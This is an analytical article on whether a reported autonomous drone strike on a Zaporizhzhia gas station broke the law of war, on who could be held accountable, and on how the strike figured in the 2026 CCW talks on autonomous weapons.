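Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons sets out two tests for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

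A battle tank or a military radar passes the first test by its nature. A city gas station usually passes it only while it is in military use, for instance when an army refuels its trucks there. Similarly, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while it is used that way. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, also requires attackers to presume in case of doubt that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. An attacker therefore needs evidence about this particular station at about this time, because if it were enough that soldiers buy fuel too, every gas station in Ukraine would be a target.

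The published accounts of the July strike mention no military use of the station. Ukrainian officials would have had a reason to leave out any such use, and some soldiers probably do fill up at ordinary pumps in a city so near the front. But no known Russian statement offers evidence of military use either. On the facts as reported, the station was a civilian object, and sending an armed drone there was unlawful.

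The same would be true of a shell, a piloted drone or a missile flying to coordinates. Whoever chose the station broke the rule by launching a weapon at it, and the attack was unlawful whichever propane tank the software then selected.

### What the operators had to check

The answer changes if Russian planners knew that Ukrainian troops were using the station. The propane tanks might then have been a lawful target, and the planners' duties to the people nearby would matter more. They had to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose a weapon and a time that kept civilian harm low, and they had to warn civilians if circumstances allowed. They also had to call off the attack if it became clear that the target was not military, or if they expected civilian harm that was excessive compared with the military advantage. Whether the expected harm was excessive depends on what they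 could foresee at launch, so the death toll does not settle it.

With an autonomous weapon, people have to do nearly all of the legal assessment in advance. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can make the assessment afterwards. On this view, the user must be satisfied before activating the weapon that every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active, would be lawful.

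The operators had only one gas station to assess, but customers come and go by the minute, so nobody could know at launch who would be near the tanks when the drone arrived. Without a live link, nobody could call off the strike after launch.

Russia also had remotely piloted Molniyas. Jamming may have made them unreliable over the city, and the law requires only what is feasible. But attacking at night, when few people buy fuel, would have required no radio link.

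Additional Protocol I also requires states to review the legality of a new weapon before they use it. The ICRC holds that a weapon needs a new review when the way it selects targets changes, which would cover a Molniya with new recognition software. It is not known whether Russia carried out such a review. Testing the drone over an inhabited city suggests its makers did not yet know how well it worked.

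### A category and a victim

A state is responsible when it breaks the law of war, and Additional Protocol I makes Russia responsible for everything its armed forces do. Convicting an individual is harder, because a prosecutor usually has to prove what that person knew and intended.

In an essay published three days before the Geneva conference, the international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz used the July strike to argue that autonomous weapons make it very difficult to hold anyone responsible. The law treats an attack as the result of one human decision. When a drone flies without a link, people can be held responsible only for what they did before launch, and they never saw the object it attacked. They trained the software to recognise a type of target and left it to select which one to attack. Because the operators had selected only a category, he asked who had intended the three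 deaths. He accepts that such an attack could still breach the duty to verify targets, but he thinks a commander whose weapon "kills unforeseeably in an unobserved window" would probably escape prosecution.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* argues that algorithms nobody can interpret make it hard to prove that developers, commanders or the people who deploy the weapon acted with intent or even negligence.

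Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, had rejected this line of argument in 2013, in a reply to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban. He argued that a person can still be responsible when no person is involved at the moment of firing. In his view, anyone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for doing so, as is a commander who knew or should have known about it and did nothing. Even if nobody programmed the weapon for crimes, it may be unable to tell civilians from combatants. Schmitt thought that an operator who uses such a weapon where the two are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as does whoever ordered its use.

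For the July strike, Schmitt's argument is stronger on most points. By the Ukrainian account, the operators had picked out one gas station, not just a category of target, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz's own summary of the facts includes this. Deaths at a working gas station were also foreseeable.

A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone meant to kill Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin or Roman Karpiy. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which has jurisdiction over crimes committed in Ukraine, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at a civilian object. The attack need not succeed, so it would not matter that the drone hit a wall or whether its software had found a tank by then. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians on this charge, among others, over strikes on Ukraine's power grid.

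Schmitt's own example fits the strike less neatly. An indiscriminate attack strikes military and civilian targets without distinction. If there was no military target at the station, the operators aimed at a civilian object, which is a different and simpler charge. If there was one, his example applies, because software trained to find propane tanks cannot tell whose fuel is in them. However, the court's statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused knew the attack would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians, not just that it might. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's pessimism is therefore reasonable if there was a military target at the station.

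His argument is even stronger for other cases in which software may have chosen where to strike as well as what to strike. If the V2Us over Velykyi Burluk left a planned mission and attacked a market instead, the people who launched them could truthfully say that they had not sent the drones there.

Schmitt's rules describe the kinds of people who may be guilty, but not which individuals are. An officer may have picked the station and told the drone's crew that it was a military fuel depot. In that case the officer would have had the necessary intent, but the crew would not. The case against the developers is weaker, because they may have trained the software to recognise propane tanks so that it could attack them on military bases. A prosecutor would need orders, messages or witnesses, most of which are in Russia. This evidence would be just as hard to get if a pilot had flown the drone.

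The lack of a pilot might, in one respect, make it easier to establish who was responsible. The drone had to carry its instructions on board, and Ukrainian investigators say they could read its computer. If the route to the station is stored there, it records a human choice that the wreckage of a piloted drone might not preserve.

### Whether weapons that can see spare civilians

Schmitt also opposed a ban because autonomous weapons might protect civilians. An unguided shell can land well away from its target and cannot detect who is there. A weapon with a camera could in principle find the one military vehicle in a street and leave the others alone. Schmitt feared that governments would ban such weapons before anyone understood their potential, though he conceded that nobody could yet show they would do less harm than weapons under human control.

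The argument has continued since then. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers critics who consider him too optimistic about the technology. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) contends that opponents misread the rule of distinction and overlook how armies develop and use these weapons. On the other side, Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that machines will aim with unprecedented accuracy and thinks the comparison between machines and humans is flawed. But Bo also rejects the critics' usual view that gaps in accountability are inevitable.

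There is no sign that the July drone's computer vision protected anyone. Such drones reportedly run YOLOv5, whose standard version can recognise people, so a developer could have added a rule that stops the dive when people are near the tank. No account of the code mentions such a rule. Accuracy protects civilians only if destroying the target will not harm them, and a drone that hits a propane tank precisely may kill more bystanders than a shell that misses it.

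This does not refute Schmitt, because his argument is about commanders who try to spare people, and those who sent the drone seem not to have tried. A commander who does try might well kill fewer people with a camera-guided drone than with unguided rockets.

The Red Cross replies that unguided rockets may be the wrong comparison. In its view, a weapon's technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions, and using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take measures that another weapon would have allowed. If a piloted drone is available and its pilot could break off the attack, the law may require the attacker to use it. It may also require choosing an autonomous weapon that a person can switch off over one that nobody can. Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross adds in Al-Monitor (2026) that armies now use autonomous weapons in "broader environments", which increases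 the risk to civilians. A weapon that is more accurate in a test may still kill more civilians if its accuracy leads an army to use it in cities.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only targets that are military objectives by nature, and only in places without civilians. It would also require human supervision or, where necessary, self-destruction.

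The ban on targeting people would probably not have covered the July drone, which was looking for propane tanks. The restrictions would have covered it for at least two reasons, because a propane tank is not a military objective by nature and there were civilians at the station. Under such a treaty, nobody would need to find out whether soldiers had bought fuel there that week. New rules would be most useful on this point, because existing law already forbids attacking a civilian gas station but leaves room for argument about how the station was used.

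### How campaigners used the strike

The Times published its account twelve weeks before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, where the treaty's 128 parties were to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The day after publication, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called the conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. They were renewing a joint appeal from 2023, so their demand predated the strike.

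Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, invoked the deaths most directly. In his September speech, he said the reports horrified him and called for a prompt ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, AFPBB News reported. On 13 November, he appealed again for binding rules and said that machines should not make decisions about human life, according to Haberler's *BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk, otonom silahlara acil bağlayıcı kural istedi* (2026).

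Journalists also linked the strike to the treaty talks. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) mentioned the coming vote on negotiations directly beneath its headline. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, whose essay appeared on the day of Türk's second appeal, presented the strike as a reason for diplomats to start work on a treaty.

The strike is much less prominent in coverage of the conference itself. António Guterres opened the conference with a video message calling for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* quotes the message without mentioning Zaporizhzhia. Neither Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a detailed account of the last days, nor Jurist's report on the outcome mentions the strike or quotes anyone who did.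 Løvold quotes the director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, who speaks of weapons on "the battlefield" in general.

Delegates held part of the negotiation behind closed doors, so someone may have raised the case there. Ukraine had the most obvious reason to raise it, but it was also testing drones that select their own targets. Governments that hoped to win Russia's consent may not have wanted to begin with an accusation.

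### The decision in Geneva

The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. The CCW works by consensus, which in practice gives every party a veto. On the first day, Russia used its veto to block the agenda.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to Jurist. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, repeats a Swiss news report that nearly 100 had spoken in favour, a slightly stronger claim than Stop Killer Robots made. A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

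The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, a position it had set out in a 2024 working paper. Løvold writes that an expert group had already weakened its report on the subject in September under pressure from both countries.

Løvold describes how the text then shrank. By Thursday evening the key passages of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though few delegates seemed to know what that was. The majority gave up the word "protocol" during the night. At about two in the morning the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they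 were gone by half past three. Its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

Only a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" remained. The group of governmental experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Both descriptions are fair, since the experts must now produce a text, but Russia and the United States can each still stop it from becoming law.

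Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines that way, and it greatly reduced the number of victims. Several military powers, including Russia, never joined the ban, and Russia could stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons as well.

No source shows that the strike changed any government's position. Evidence of a change would be that a state opposed or avoided binding rules before 24 August, then supported them in November and gave the deaths as a reason. Russia was making the same argument two years before its drone struck Zaporizhzhia, and the states that led the push for a protocol are not known to have cited the strike.
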